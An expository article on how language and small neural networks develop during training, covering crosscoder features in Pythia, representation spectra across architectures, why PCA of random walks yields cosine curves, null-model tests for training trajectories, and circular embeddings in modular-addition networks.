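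The directions with the largest eigenvalues aren't the most useful ones either. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten leading directions of Pythia-1B's representations, accuracy on SciQ fell from 0.838 to 0.225, about the level of guessing among four answers. Removing the leading directions instead did little harm to accuracy.

### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Crosscoders can track the content of a model's representations during pretraining. They extend the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a dictionary of features, each with its own direction, and rebuilds every activation vector from a few of them. A crosscoder learns one dictionary for several checkpoints at once, which avoids having to match separate dictionaries afterwards, as separate PCA fits would also require.

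For a token x, it combines the activations from all checkpoints into one list of feature strengths fᵢ(x), most of them zero. Each checkpoint c has its own vector wᵢᶜ for every feature. The crosscoder rebuilds that checkpoint's activation as the sum of fᵢ(x) wᵢᶜ over all features, plus a constant. Training minimizes

Σ_c ‖a_c(x) − â_c(x)‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖wᵢᶜ‖

where a_c is the real activation, â_c the rebuilt one and λ a weight that balances the two terms. The first term is the rebuilding error, and the second charges for every feature in use. If a feature doesn't help at a checkpoint, the charge shrinks its vector there to almost nothing. The length of wᵢᶜ therefore indicates how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint c. A length near zero is not proof of absence, because the charge shrinks weak features too.

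In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) applied this to 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using a middle layer of each. The untrained networks already had some features, which respond to particular tokens. These weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then faded. Most other features began to form around step 1,000. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token arose mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the same text, arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that depend on the wider context.

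More complex features tended to peak later, but the relationship was weak. Another language model rated 100 features for complexity, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each feature peaked, accounting for about a tenth of the variance.

Features tended to last once they formed, and most were present in over 60% of the 32 checkpoints. Only 21 of those checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a feature that forms at step 1,000 has to last almost to the end of training to exceed 60%.

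Ge and colleagues also report a turning point around step 1,000, and find that feature directions before it are nearly perpendicular to those after it. This is less striking than it seems because the statistic covers features that emerge during training. Before these features emerge, their vectors are close to zero, so their directions are probably mostly noise. Random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

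The loss dropped steeply before most features formed. During those first steps, the models' predictions came to match the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs. Ge and colleagues therefore divide pretraining into a statistical phase and a feature-learning phase.

### Which features matter for grammar

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, used fewer checkpoints and measured what features contribute to a task. They studied subject–verb agreement, as in choosing "are" over "is" after a plural subject. A feature's indirect effect (IE) is how much the model's preference for the correct verb drops when researchers set the feature to zero, which Bayazit and colleagues estimated from gradients. To assign the feature to checkpoints, they divide the size of its effect at each one by the total:

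RelIE_c = |IE_c| / Σ_k |IE_k|

In Pythia-1B, agreement accuracy rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, or roughly steps 64 to 2,000. This interval includes the point where Ge and colleagues saw most features begin to form. A crosscoder for three checkpoints then gave values such as these:

| Feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | 286 billion tokens |
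|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Detectors for word fragments became less important and detectors for grammatical categories became more important, even after accuracy had levelled off. OLMo-1B showed a similar but slower shift that continued to 3 trillion tokens. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, features shared by several languages replaced some features specific to one language. By the end of training, many of the most important features for agreement were shared by English, French, Spanish and Portuguese, but fewer were shared between these languages and Hindi or Arabic.

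RelIE ignores the sign of an effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at another looks evenly shared. The evidence for the trend towards abstraction depends on people labelling features from example texts. Bayazit and colleagues found early features harder to interpret, so the labellers may have missed some early abstractions.

### Seeds and the timing of the phases

The spectrum and crosscoder studies used one training run per model, so they can't show whether another seed would give the same phases. Van der Wal and colleagues partly checked this by training linear classifiers on the representations of models at five sizes and across seeds, for seven tasks such as identifying parts of speech. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and mostly levelled off by step 10,000. The classifiers' directions changed a lot between neighbouring checkpoints during that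 period and less afterwards. The curves for different sizes were very similar, with average correlations of 0.94 to 0.99.

The transition at step 1,000 is therefore not specific to one seed, but it could still result from the training recipe. The learning rate in these runs rises until about step 2,000 and then falls, and van der Wal and colleagues note that how fast the classifiers' directions change roughly follows the learning rate. Runs with a longer or shorter warmup would show whether the timing of the transition depends on the learning rate schedule.

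Seeds with similar average scores can still answer individual questions differently. On two multiple-choice tests, agreement between seeds peaked around step 1,000 at a Cohen's kappa of 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed. Early answers probably reflect word frequencies, which hardly differ between seeds.

Two of the ten runs with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in loss and drops in accuracy. None of the smaller models did. Only one seed is available for each larger model, so nobody can tell from the public checkpoints whether that run is typical.

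### Transformers and state-space models

State-space models such as Mamba carry information forward in a fixed-size memory that they update at every token, whereas attention draws on all earlier tokens directly. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformer and state-space representations most directly in *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*. They paired Pythia-1.4B with Mamba-1.4B and the transformer Falcon-7B with FalconMamba-7B, and recorded about 500,000 token vectors per layer from the same texts.

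In all but the final layers, the state-space models had a higher RankMe, and PC1 held a much smaller share of their variance. PC1's share also differed by layer type within Jamba2, a hybrid model, rising after each attention layer and falling over the Mamba layers that followed. Because this happens inside one trained network, differences in data or seed can't explain it.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compute RankMe from singular values, while Li and colleagues use eigenvalues, so their scores are not comparable. Singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues, up to a constant. A spectrum with 90% of its variance on PC1 and 0.1% on each of 100 other components scores 59 when RankMe is computed from singular values and 2.2 when it is computed from eigenvalues.

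Mamba also isn't representative of all alternatives to attention. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) reports that, on one set of documents, the rank of Mamba-1.4B's final layer was only 36% of the highest rank in any of its layers. In DeltaNet-1.3B, a different recurrent design, the final layer's rank was equal to the highest in any of its layers.

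At a finer scale, the two architectures were much more alike. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared each token's ten nearest neighbours in both models and found that many were the same in layers at similar depths. By step 5,000, about 4% of the way through training, Pythia's neighbourhoods already matched those of the fully trained Mamba. The share of variance on PC1 did not stabilize until about 25% of the way through. RankMe rose and then fell, as in the expansion and compression that Li and colleagues described.

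They also report that CKA between the architectures was low for general text but high for sentences about a single relation, such as people's occupations. They first whitened the vectors, rescaling them so that all directions had equal variance over general text. Small probe sets inflate CKA, and whitening increases the inflation. For unrelated vectors spread evenly over 2,048 dimensions, the score would be about 0.2 with 10,000 items and 0.67 with 1,000. The general text had about 10,000 tokens, so a relation with far fewer sentences would score higher for this reason alone. The gap also appeared without whitening, where the inflation should be smaller, so it is probably partly real. The timing result is more reliable because the number of items stays the same across checkpoints.

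Networks that agree on one measure can still differ in important ways. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that transformers, two kinds of recurrent network and simple word embeddings all learn number representations with components that repeat every 2, 5 or 10, but only some of them arrange the numbers so that a linear classifier can recover the remainder after dividing by those periods.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz had checkpoints only for Pythia, so they could not compare how the two architectures develop. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) used a better design for that comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*. They trained small versions of Pythia, Mamba and RWKV (a modern recurrent network), with 130 to 169 million parameters and six seeds per architecture. For a given seed, all three models trained on the same text in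 the same order, with the same tokenizer. Michaelov and colleagues released 73 checkpoints per run, 1,314 in all.

They compared the models' predictions, however, rather than their representations. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two models gave to the same words had a correlation of at least 0.93, whether the models differed in architecture or only in seed. The predictions of all three architectures first matched the frequencies of single words, then those of longer and longer sequences. This happened in fewer steps than in the original Pythia models, even though each step covered only a quarter as many tokens, so the timing doesn't depend only on the amount of text.

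The high correlations are weaker evidence about architecture than they seem. Word frequency, five-word sequences and similarity to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. If such shared patterns explain 90% of the variance in two models in the same way, the models' log-probabilities correlate at 0.9 even if everything else the models have learned is unrelated. Correlating what remains after removing the shared patterns would be a stricter test. Michaelov and colleagues or others could also compute RankMe at the same checkpoints for all three architectures to test the toy model's implication that the phases don't depend on attention.

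## Why PCA draws smooth curves from a random walk

Mao and colleagues plotted training runs by their predictions, with one point for each checkpoint. In 2016, Eliana Lorch had plotted a network's checkpoints by their weights, using PCA to project them from a space with one dimension per weight. The paths were smooth arcs and loops. Some were Lissajous curves, which a point traces when its two coordinates oscillate at different frequencies. *Spaghetti's Shadows are Spirali-Shaped* (2020), a blog post about the effect, calls the oscillations in Lorch's plots strange and hard to explain.

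Later work found that the first two components held most of the variance, which suggested that training follows a simple path that lies almost in a plane. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) showed that a random walk looks much the same under PCA. Each step of a random walk goes in a random direction from where the last one ended, so the walk involves no learning and has no destination.

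### From random steps to cosines

The argument has four steps.

1. Each position is a sum of steps. After t steps the walk is at x_t = ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξ_t, where the ξ are the random steps.
2. In a space with many dimensions, random steps are nearly perpendicular. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions. If the steps have length 1, the dot product of a step with itself is 1, and with any other step it is close to 0.
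3. The table of dot products between positions is therefore almost fixed in advance. Positions x_s and x_t share all the steps up to the earlier of the two times and no others, so x_s · x_t ≈ min(s, t). The random directions have dropped out. PCA coordinates depend only on this table, as the first section showed, so the plot is almost fixed too.
4. After double centring, the eigenvectors of the table are cosines.

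A walk with four positions is small enough to check by hand. The dot products are min(s, t), and double centring turns them into this table:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.875 | 0.125 | −0.375 | −0.625 |
| x₂ | 0.125 | 0.375 | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| x₃ | −0.375 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| x₄ | −0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 | 0.875 |

Multiplying the table by (1, −1, −1, 1) gives (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5), so (1, −1, −1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.5. Its entries are one full cosine wave sampled at four points. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, 1.71, is (0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92), which is half a wave. The eigenvector with the smallest nonzero eigenvalue, 0.29, is one and a half waves.

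The same thing happens at any length, because the table results from adding up the steps twice, once for its rows and once for its columns. Undoing both sums means taking second differences, and a cosine keeps its shape under that operation. For u(t) = cos(πk(t − ½)/n),

2u(t) − u(t − 1) − u(t + 1) = 2(1 − cos(πk/n)) · u(t)

The eigenvalue of the table is the inverse of that factor:

λₖ = 1 / (2(1 − cos(πk/n))) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

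The eigenvalues sum to about n²/6, so component k accounts for a fraction 6/(π²k²) of the variance. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein derive this result differently, using an approximation that becomes exact for long walks.

| Component | Share of variance | Course over the walk |
|---|---|---|
| PC1 | 61% | Half a wave, from one extreme to the other |
| PC2 | 15% | One wave, out and back |
| PC3 | 7% | One and a half waves |

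The first 12 components hold about 95%, however many thousand dimensions the walk has.

### Parabolas and loops

If θ runs from 0 to 180 degrees over the walk, PC1 is proportional to cos θ and PC2 to cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting PC2 against PC1 gives a parabola. Plotting PC3 against PC1 gives an S-shaped curve, because cos 3θ = 4cos³θ − 3cos θ. Plotting PC3 against PC2 gives a curve with a loop, which crosses itself at a point it reaches one sixth and again five sixths of the way through the walk.

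All three can easily be mistaken for signs of learning. The parabola looks as if one property of the network (PC1) changes steadily while another (PC2) grows until halfway through training and then fades. A token's path through the layers of a transformer can be misread in the same way, because each layer adds an update to the residual stream. PC1 may then look like depth, and PC2 like a process that peaks in the middle layers.

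Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The first five components mostly differed from their predicted courses by less than the width of the plotted lines. The result also holds when steps are more likely in some directions than others, as long as they average zero and vary in many more dimensions than there are steps. With 1,000 steps in 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but still recognizable. With momentum, a common training method in which each update carries over part of the previous one, the components were still cosines, but the leading ones accounted for more of the variance.

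A single walk also does well on explained stress, the measure that Mao and colleagues used for their prediction trajectories. With eigenvalues proportional to 1/k², three axes score

1 − √(Σₖ>₃ k⁻⁴ / Σₖ k⁻⁴) ≈ 0.92

This 92% was calculated from the two formulas and is not a published result. It is higher than the 76% that Mao and colleagues found for their training images, but their figure covers thousands of runs. A similar calculation gives 100 unrelated walks from a common starting point a score of only about 1.5% in three dimensions, because each walk needs its own directions. So although a single random walk can have a low dimension, many runs together can have one only if they have something in common.

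### Real training compared with the walk

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, and recorded the weights at every step for 1,500 steps at the start, middle and end of training. The ResNet-50 has about 25 million weights, so to make PCA feasible they projected these at random into 30,000 dimensions, which roughly preserves the dot products.

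The ResNet's plots from the middle of training looked almost identical to those of a random walk, and so did its variances from PC2 onwards. PC1 held more of the variance than it would in a random walk, especially at the end of training, and the tips of the parabola turned slightly outward. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein take this as a sign of drift, meaning the network kept moving in a consistent direction over long stretches.

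A fairly modest drift can raise PC1's share of the variance a lot. If a walk also drifts steadily in one direction, and the drift carries it as far from its start as the random steps typically do, PC1's calculated share rises from 61% to about 73%. If the drift carries it 3.4 times as far, the share is 94%.

The linear classifier departed from the walk in another way. Its path was more directed than a random walk at first, and by the middle of training its variances had flattened apart from PC1. They then resembled those of an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, a random walk with a pull towards a centre:

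x_t = (1 − α) x_{t−1} + ξ_t

In many dimensions, such a walk moves outward until the pull balances the random steps, then wanders at that distance from the centre. It looks like a free walk over a short stretch, but the smooth curves in the PCA plot break up over a longer one. In simulations of 1,000 steps, the curves were almost unchanged with α = 0.0001 and unrecognizable with α = 0.1.

Over the whole of training, both models looked more like a walk whose steps shrink exponentially, because the largest updates come early. Their PCA curves over this period had long tails.

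The ResNet classified 71.5% of the validation images correctly, so it learned a great deal during a run that looks much like a random walk. In a space of 25 million dimensions, updates can each improve the network a little and still be almost perpendicular to one another, and PCA then gives the same cosines as for a random walk. So the plot isn't evidence that the network moved at random either.

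### When a turning point is real

People who know this mathematics can still be misled by the curves. Two researchers working on modular addition ran a sampler, a program that moves at random around the weights of a trained network. Every large-scale measurement showed that the sampler was unbiased. But a PCA plot showed smooth curves that looked directed, so they concluded that the sampler was drifting in some hidden direction. One of them later ran PCA on a plain random walk and saw similar plots.

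It would also be a mistake to dismiss every arc, because if a network really learns in stages, PC2 may turn where one stage ends and the next begins. Suppose a network's weights move in a straight line along direction A, then turn and move along a perpendicular direction B. Checkpoints that have moved along B have already finished moving along A, so progress along the two directions is positively correlated. PC1 therefore combines them with the same sign, and PC2 with opposite signs. PC2 rises throughout the first stage and falls throughout the second, turning exactly at the corner, whether the first stage takes up half of the checkpoints or a tenth.

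More generally, PC1 may act as a developmental clock, with PC2 turning near the midpoint of development even if that is far from the middle of the run in training steps. This claim has only a partial proof. It also doesn't distinguish developmental stages from every kind of random walk, since a walk with shrinking steps turns early too. So a turning point needs support from a measurement that doesn't depend on PCA.

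Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues had such a measurement in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025). They trained 24 small transformers to continue sequences of number pairs. Each sequence follows a hidden linear rule plus noise, and the model has to work out the rule from the examples so far. The number of different rules used in training varied by model, from one for the first to 32,768 for another and no limit for the last.

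A model can do well by memorizing the list of rules or by using ridge regression. A model that memorizes weighs each rule by how well it fits the examples, which gives the lowest error on the training rules. Ridge regression is a standard method for fitting a line, and it also works for rules outside the list. By the end of training, models given up to 128 rules behaved as if they had memorized the list, while those given 362 or more behaved like ridge regression. Models given an intermediate number of rules first approached ridge regression, then moved away from it and memorized the list.

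Carroll and colleagues recorded each model's predictions on the same 512 sequences at 2,203 checkpoints and fitted one PCA to all the models. On the plot of PC2 against PC1, the paths of models with intermediate-length lists of rules bent towards ridge regression before turning towards memorization. They warn that such turning points can be Lissajous artefacts, and they trust these only because they agree with the loss on new rules, which fell and then rose again. The loss reached its minimum at step 2,570 for 16 rules and step 14,700 for 128, and PC2 turned at about the same times.

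This is good evidence, because the loss comes from different sequences and involves no PCA. Ordinary random walks recorded at the same checkpoints would all turn at the same point, regardless of the number of rules. Two other checks support the same conclusion. The positions of the ideal strategies on the plot come from formulas, and Carroll and colleagues left them out of the PCA fit. PC2 also depends most on predictions from the third to fifth examples, and the two strategies differ most on early examples.

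The first two components of the joint fit explained 27.5% of the variance. By calculation, any two components would explain only about 7% for 24 unrelated random walks with a common start and evenly spaced checkpoints. The 76% figure is for a single random walk, so it is the wrong comparison for a joint fit.

The curves also depend on which checkpoints are included. About 1,500 of the checkpoints in this study were evenly spaced, and the rest were spaced logarithmically, which puts many of them early in training. PCA on the logarithmic checkpoints alone gave curves similar to those from the full set, but PCA on the evenly spaced ones gave quite different curves. PCA finds the directions of greatest variance across all the points, so adding checkpoints to one period of training gives that period more weight.

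### Stages found without PCA

The same research group had earlier used PCA to look for stages in training. The summary *stagewise development in neural networks* describes two methods: PCA of a model's outputs over training and an estimate called the local learning coefficient. The later version of the study, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024), defined the stages by the local learning coefficient alone.

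The coefficient λ describes how the loss behaves around a set of weights. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. For a single weight w, λ is ½ if the loss is w² and ¼ if it is the flatter w⁴. A lower λ means more ways to change the weights without raising the loss much. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout training and placed a boundary wherever its curve levelled off.

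In a language model with 3 million parameters, the first stage lasted until step 900, when the model's predictions closely matched the frequencies of token pairs. By step 6,500, the model had learned common longer sequences. Over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000, it formed the attention heads behind induction, an ability that also emerged in Pythia. Separate measurements of predictions and attention showed each of these changes. Training runs with five different seeds went through similar stages up to step 17,000.

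The method has its own problems. The boundaries depend on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how far apart the checkpoints are. The theory also defines λ only at a minimum of the loss, where a network in training usually isn't, and Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change corresponding to the last stage. But a random walk's cosines can't produce these boundaries, so a match between a boundary and a turning point in PCA is informative.

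Hoogland and colleagues also found Lissajous curves in the vectors their language model learns for each of 1,024 positions in a text. PCA plots of these vectors gradually turned into Lissajous curves during training. By step 6,400, PC1 explained 94.2% of the variance, well above the random walk's 61%, and they concluded that the vectors lie roughly along a line, possibly a curved one. The comparison rules out a walk without drift, but not one with the strong drift calculated above, which would have the same share and is also close to a line.

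### The spiral in language-model pretraining

*Revealing Language Model Trajectories via Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) reports that Pythia models move in a spiral during pretraining. The study represented each checkpoint as a vector of the log-probabilities it gives to about 10,000 texts, centred so that squared distances between checkpoints approximate the KL divergence between them. These vectors are comparable across model sizes, and the study used five sizes, from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

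The spiral appeared after several processing steps. For each model, the analysis first reduced the checkpoints to three dimensions with t-SNE, a nonlinear method that tries to keep near neighbours together but preserves larger distances poorly. It then applied PCA to the second half of the run, from step 67,000 onwards. PC1 followed the overall direction of the path, and plotting PC2 against PC3 gave a rough circle. The period was taken as the delay at a particular peak in the correlation between PC3 and a delayed copy of itself.

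| Model size | Period in training steps |
|---|---|
| 410 million | 30,000 |
| 1 billion | 13,000 |
| 1.4 billion | 15,000 |
| 2.8 billion | 14,000 |
| 6.9 billion | 12,000 |

Kishino and colleagues leave open what caused the spiral, including whether the method produced it. They don't report running a random walk through the same analysis. That control is important because, late in training, the squared distance between two sets of weights grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps between them, as in a random walk. The squared distance between log-probabilities grew much more slowly, but the spiral could still be an artefact, because random paths with such slow growth also give wave-like components, with the variance spread over more of them.

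The cosines that PCA produces from a plain random walk don't fully explain the reported oscillations. Over the 77 checkpoints of the second half, PC3 of such a walk would have a period of about 51,000 steps, much longer than the reported periods, and PC2 plotted against PC3 would make one loop. But this prediction is for PCA on the original data, and here t-SNE was applied first. PCA with three components only rotates three-dimensional data, so any spiral was already in the t-SNE map.

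The periods may come from a t-SNE setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours the method is meant to keep close to each point. Kishino and colleagues used the default of 30 for their main map. On a smooth path with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, 30 neighbours cover about 15 checkpoints, or 15,000 steps, on either side of a point. Four of the five periods lie between 12,000 and 15,000 steps. This could be a coincidence, and the smallest model doesn't fit. An easy test would be to change the perplexity and check whether the periods change with it.

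Kishino and colleagues also applied ordinary PCA to the log-probabilities of all five models together, and they don't report a spiral there. The leading components took similar values in models of every size, so the models' paths overlapped, while lower components looked more like noise. The overlap is better evidence of shared development than the spiral is, since unrelated random walks would not overlap in a joint fit.

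### A null model from the recorded updates

A researcher can check a PCA plot of a training run against artificial runs made from its own updates:

1. Subtract each checkpoint from the next to get the list of updates.
2. Multiply each update by +1 or −1 at random, or shuffle the order of the updates.
3. Add them up again from the same starting point.
4. Repeat the whole analysis on the artificial run, including any smoothing or t-SNE.
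5. Do this several hundred times and compare the feature of interest, such as PC1's share or the time at which PC2 turns.

Flipping and shuffling answer different questions:

| Change | What stays the same | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Flipping signs | The size and timing of every update | Steady drift |
| Shuffling the order | The updates themselves and the end point | Stages, and any trend in the size of updates |

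If all the updates are perpendicular, flipping their signs doesn't change the plot, because the distances between checkpoints stay the same. A parabola that remains after flipping is therefore not evidence that the path changed direction halfway through. Shuffling the order of the updates is the better test for stages. In the example with directions A and B and stages of equal length, PC1 accounts for 80% of the variance and PC2 for 20%. If there are 1,000 updates, shuffling them makes the path almost straight and reduces PC2's share to about 0.1%.

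Shuffling works badly when the updates differ greatly in size, as they do between logarithmically spaced checkpoints, because the size differences alone make the artificial runs differ from the real one. Flipping is safer in that case. If momentum makes neighbouring updates similar, flipping or shuffling them in blocks is better. The procedure takes little compute even for large networks, because linear PCA needs only the dot products between updates. For 1,000 updates, these form a 1,000 by 1,000 table, however many weights the network has.

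A more familiar permutation test, which shuffles the values in each column of the data separately, is unsuitable here because it destroys the link between neighbouring checkpoints. The shuffled data lose almost all their smoothness, so both a real run and a random walk would look highly significant by comparison.

The null model also shows why parabolas from two architectures are not evidence that they learn alike. Two unrelated random walks of the same length have nearly identical tables of dot products between checkpoints. Their positions along PC1 over time therefore have a correlation of almost 1, up to sign. CKA is also almost 1 if a researcher computes it with checkpoints as the items. These similarities don't depend on what either network learned about any image or word.

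A joint PCA of the two networks' predictions on one probe set is more informative than separate plots. Two random walks from the same point form a single walk of twice the length if you follow one backwards to the start and then the other forwards. Their joint plot is therefore one parabola, with the common start at the bend and the two runs on opposite arms. If two architectures instead follow the same arm, their predictions have changed in similar directions, which separate plots can't show. Part of that agreement may still come from shared labels, as it may for the networks of Mao and colleagues.

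## Circles in the embeddings of networks that learn modular addition

PCA plots of a random walk show parabolas and loops that the walk doesn't contain. PCA can also hide real structure. Small networks that learn modular addition, which is addition as on a clock face, place the numbers on circles that PCA can hide.

In modular addition, the network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and has to output the remainder of a + b after division by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 6 = 2. Each number is a token with its own vector in the embedding table, and nothing in the input shows that 7 comes between 6 and 8. Researchers train the network on some of the p² pairs and test it on the rest.

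### Why a circle helps

Sums in modular addition wrap around at p, as angles do at 360 degrees. A network can use this by placing the number a at

E_a = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), with w = 2πk/p

The frequency k is the number of times the numbers go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. If p is prime, every frequency spreads the numbers evenly over the same p points, in a different order. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which takes only products of the coordinates:

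cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

A similar identity gives sin(w(a + b)). The network can then give each possible answer c a logit of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest for the correct answer.

A single frequency leaves almost no margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. With p = 113, they score 1 and 0.998. Adding the scores from several frequencies helps because answers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. With the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 at equal strength, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one 2.6. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that on the order of log p random frequencies are enough for a good margin. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew roughly with log p.

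### Watching the circles form

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on addition modulo 53 and plotted the first two principal components of its embeddings at several stages. When the network had memorized the training pairs but still failed on the test pairs, neither PCA nor t-SNE showed any structure. A circle appeared when the network reached perfect test accuracy. Researchers call this late jump in test accuracy grokking. Liu and colleagues warn that no projection is guaranteed to find structure, so the earlier plots don't prove that no circle had formed.

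*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) instead used a Fourier transform, which measures how strongly each frequency is present in the embedding table. In a one-layer transformer with p = 113, only six of the 56 possible frequencies were strong, and the network used the five listed above. Removing any of the five from the logits made the loss much worse, while removing everything except those five lowered the loss by 70%.

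They then calculated two new losses throughout training. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five frequencies are kept, and excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was increasingly relying on its circles, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. Test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed the rest of the memorized solution. The circles therefore began to form thousands of epochs before the network generalized.

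### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared two kinds of one-layer transformer trained on addition modulo 59. One kind had standard attention, and the other had constant attention, which weights all tokens equally and so amounts to adding their embeddings. Both usually learned circles, but Zhong and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of model used the circles in different algorithms.

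The Clock algorithm adds the angles with the identity above. This requires multiplication, which standard attention can provide and constant attention can't. The Pizza algorithm averages the two embeddings instead:

½(E_a + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the pairs (1, 3), (0, 4) and (10, 6) all add up to 4, and their averages lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. The lines for different sums cut the disc into slices, and the network only has to find the right slice. Pairs on opposite sides cause trouble, because (0, 6) and (1, 7) both average to the centre. With an odd p no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still end up near the centre and get weak logits:

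| Algorithm | Logit for answer c |
|---|---|
| Clock | cos(w(a + b − c)) |
| Pizza | \|cos(w(a − b)/2)\| · cos(w(a + b − c)) |

Zhong and colleagues derived two measures from these formulas. Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to E_a and E_b. It is 1 if the network uses only the sum of the embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit among pairs with the same a − b, averaged over all values of a − b and divided by the standard deviation over all pairs. It is near 0 if the logit depends mainly on a − b, as in Pizza.

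| | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only the first three circles | 91.4% | 100% |
| Algorithm | Pizza | Clock |

The embedding plots show circles in both columns, so they can't tell the algorithms apart.

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with attention between constant and standard. The learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as the attention used got closer to standard, and in wider networks this change happened at a point closer to standard attention. After several tries, a very wide network with fully standard attention also learned Pizza, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156. Architecture therefore makes one algorithm more likely without determining which one a network learns. The checkpoint matters too, because early in training a network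 with standard attention showed a Pizza-like pattern that later faded.

### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza are the same algorithm. They downloaded a Clock and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had trained, grouped the neurons after the attention layer by frequency, and applied PCA to each group's inputs. Both networks showed the same disc of averaged embeddings, with over 99% of the variance on two components, and both had neurons that responded most strongly when a was close to b. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results.

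In a simpler network that concatenates the two embeddings instead of adding them, the neurons kept the two angles separate. This gives a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, with about 25% of the variance on each of four components. The disc is a linear projection of this torus, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard all the networks as members of one family. They conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally.

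The evidence for a shared first step is strong, but the outputs can still differ. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a distance irrelevance of 0.976 to 0.990 in all its networks, so their logits hardly depend on a − b. It also shows that explained variance is a poor way to tell the algorithms apart, since the Clock and Pizza formulas each explain 81% of the variance in the other algorithm's artificial logits. A better test is how much variance the Pizza formulas explain beyond what the Clock formulas explain, which was 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza logits and at most 0.12 for the trained networks.

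Both sides agree that concatenating the embeddings gives very different results from adding them. Zhong and colleagues found that concatenation usually led to very high distance irrelevance. There is therefore better evidence that adding or concatenating the inputs makes a difference than that the type of attention does.

### Two equal frequencies under PCA

Suppose a network learns two circles of equal size, with frequencies f and g. Let φ = 2πfa/p and ψ = 2πga/p be the angles of token a on them. Up to a rotation, its embedding is

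E_a = (cos φ, sin φ, cos ψ, sin ψ)

Over all p tokens, each column averages zero and has a sum of squares of p/2, and the dot product of any two columns is zero. XᵀX is therefore p/2 times the identity matrix, so all four eigenvalues are equal and every direction in the four-dimensional space carries 25% of the variance. PCA can return any four perpendicular directions, including these:

| PC1 | PC2 | Plot |
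|---|---|---|
| cos φ | sin φ | A circle |
| cos φ | cos ψ | A Lissajous curve |
| (cos φ + cos ψ)/√2 | (sin φ + sin ψ)/√2 | A rosette, with points at distances from about 0 to √2 from the centre |

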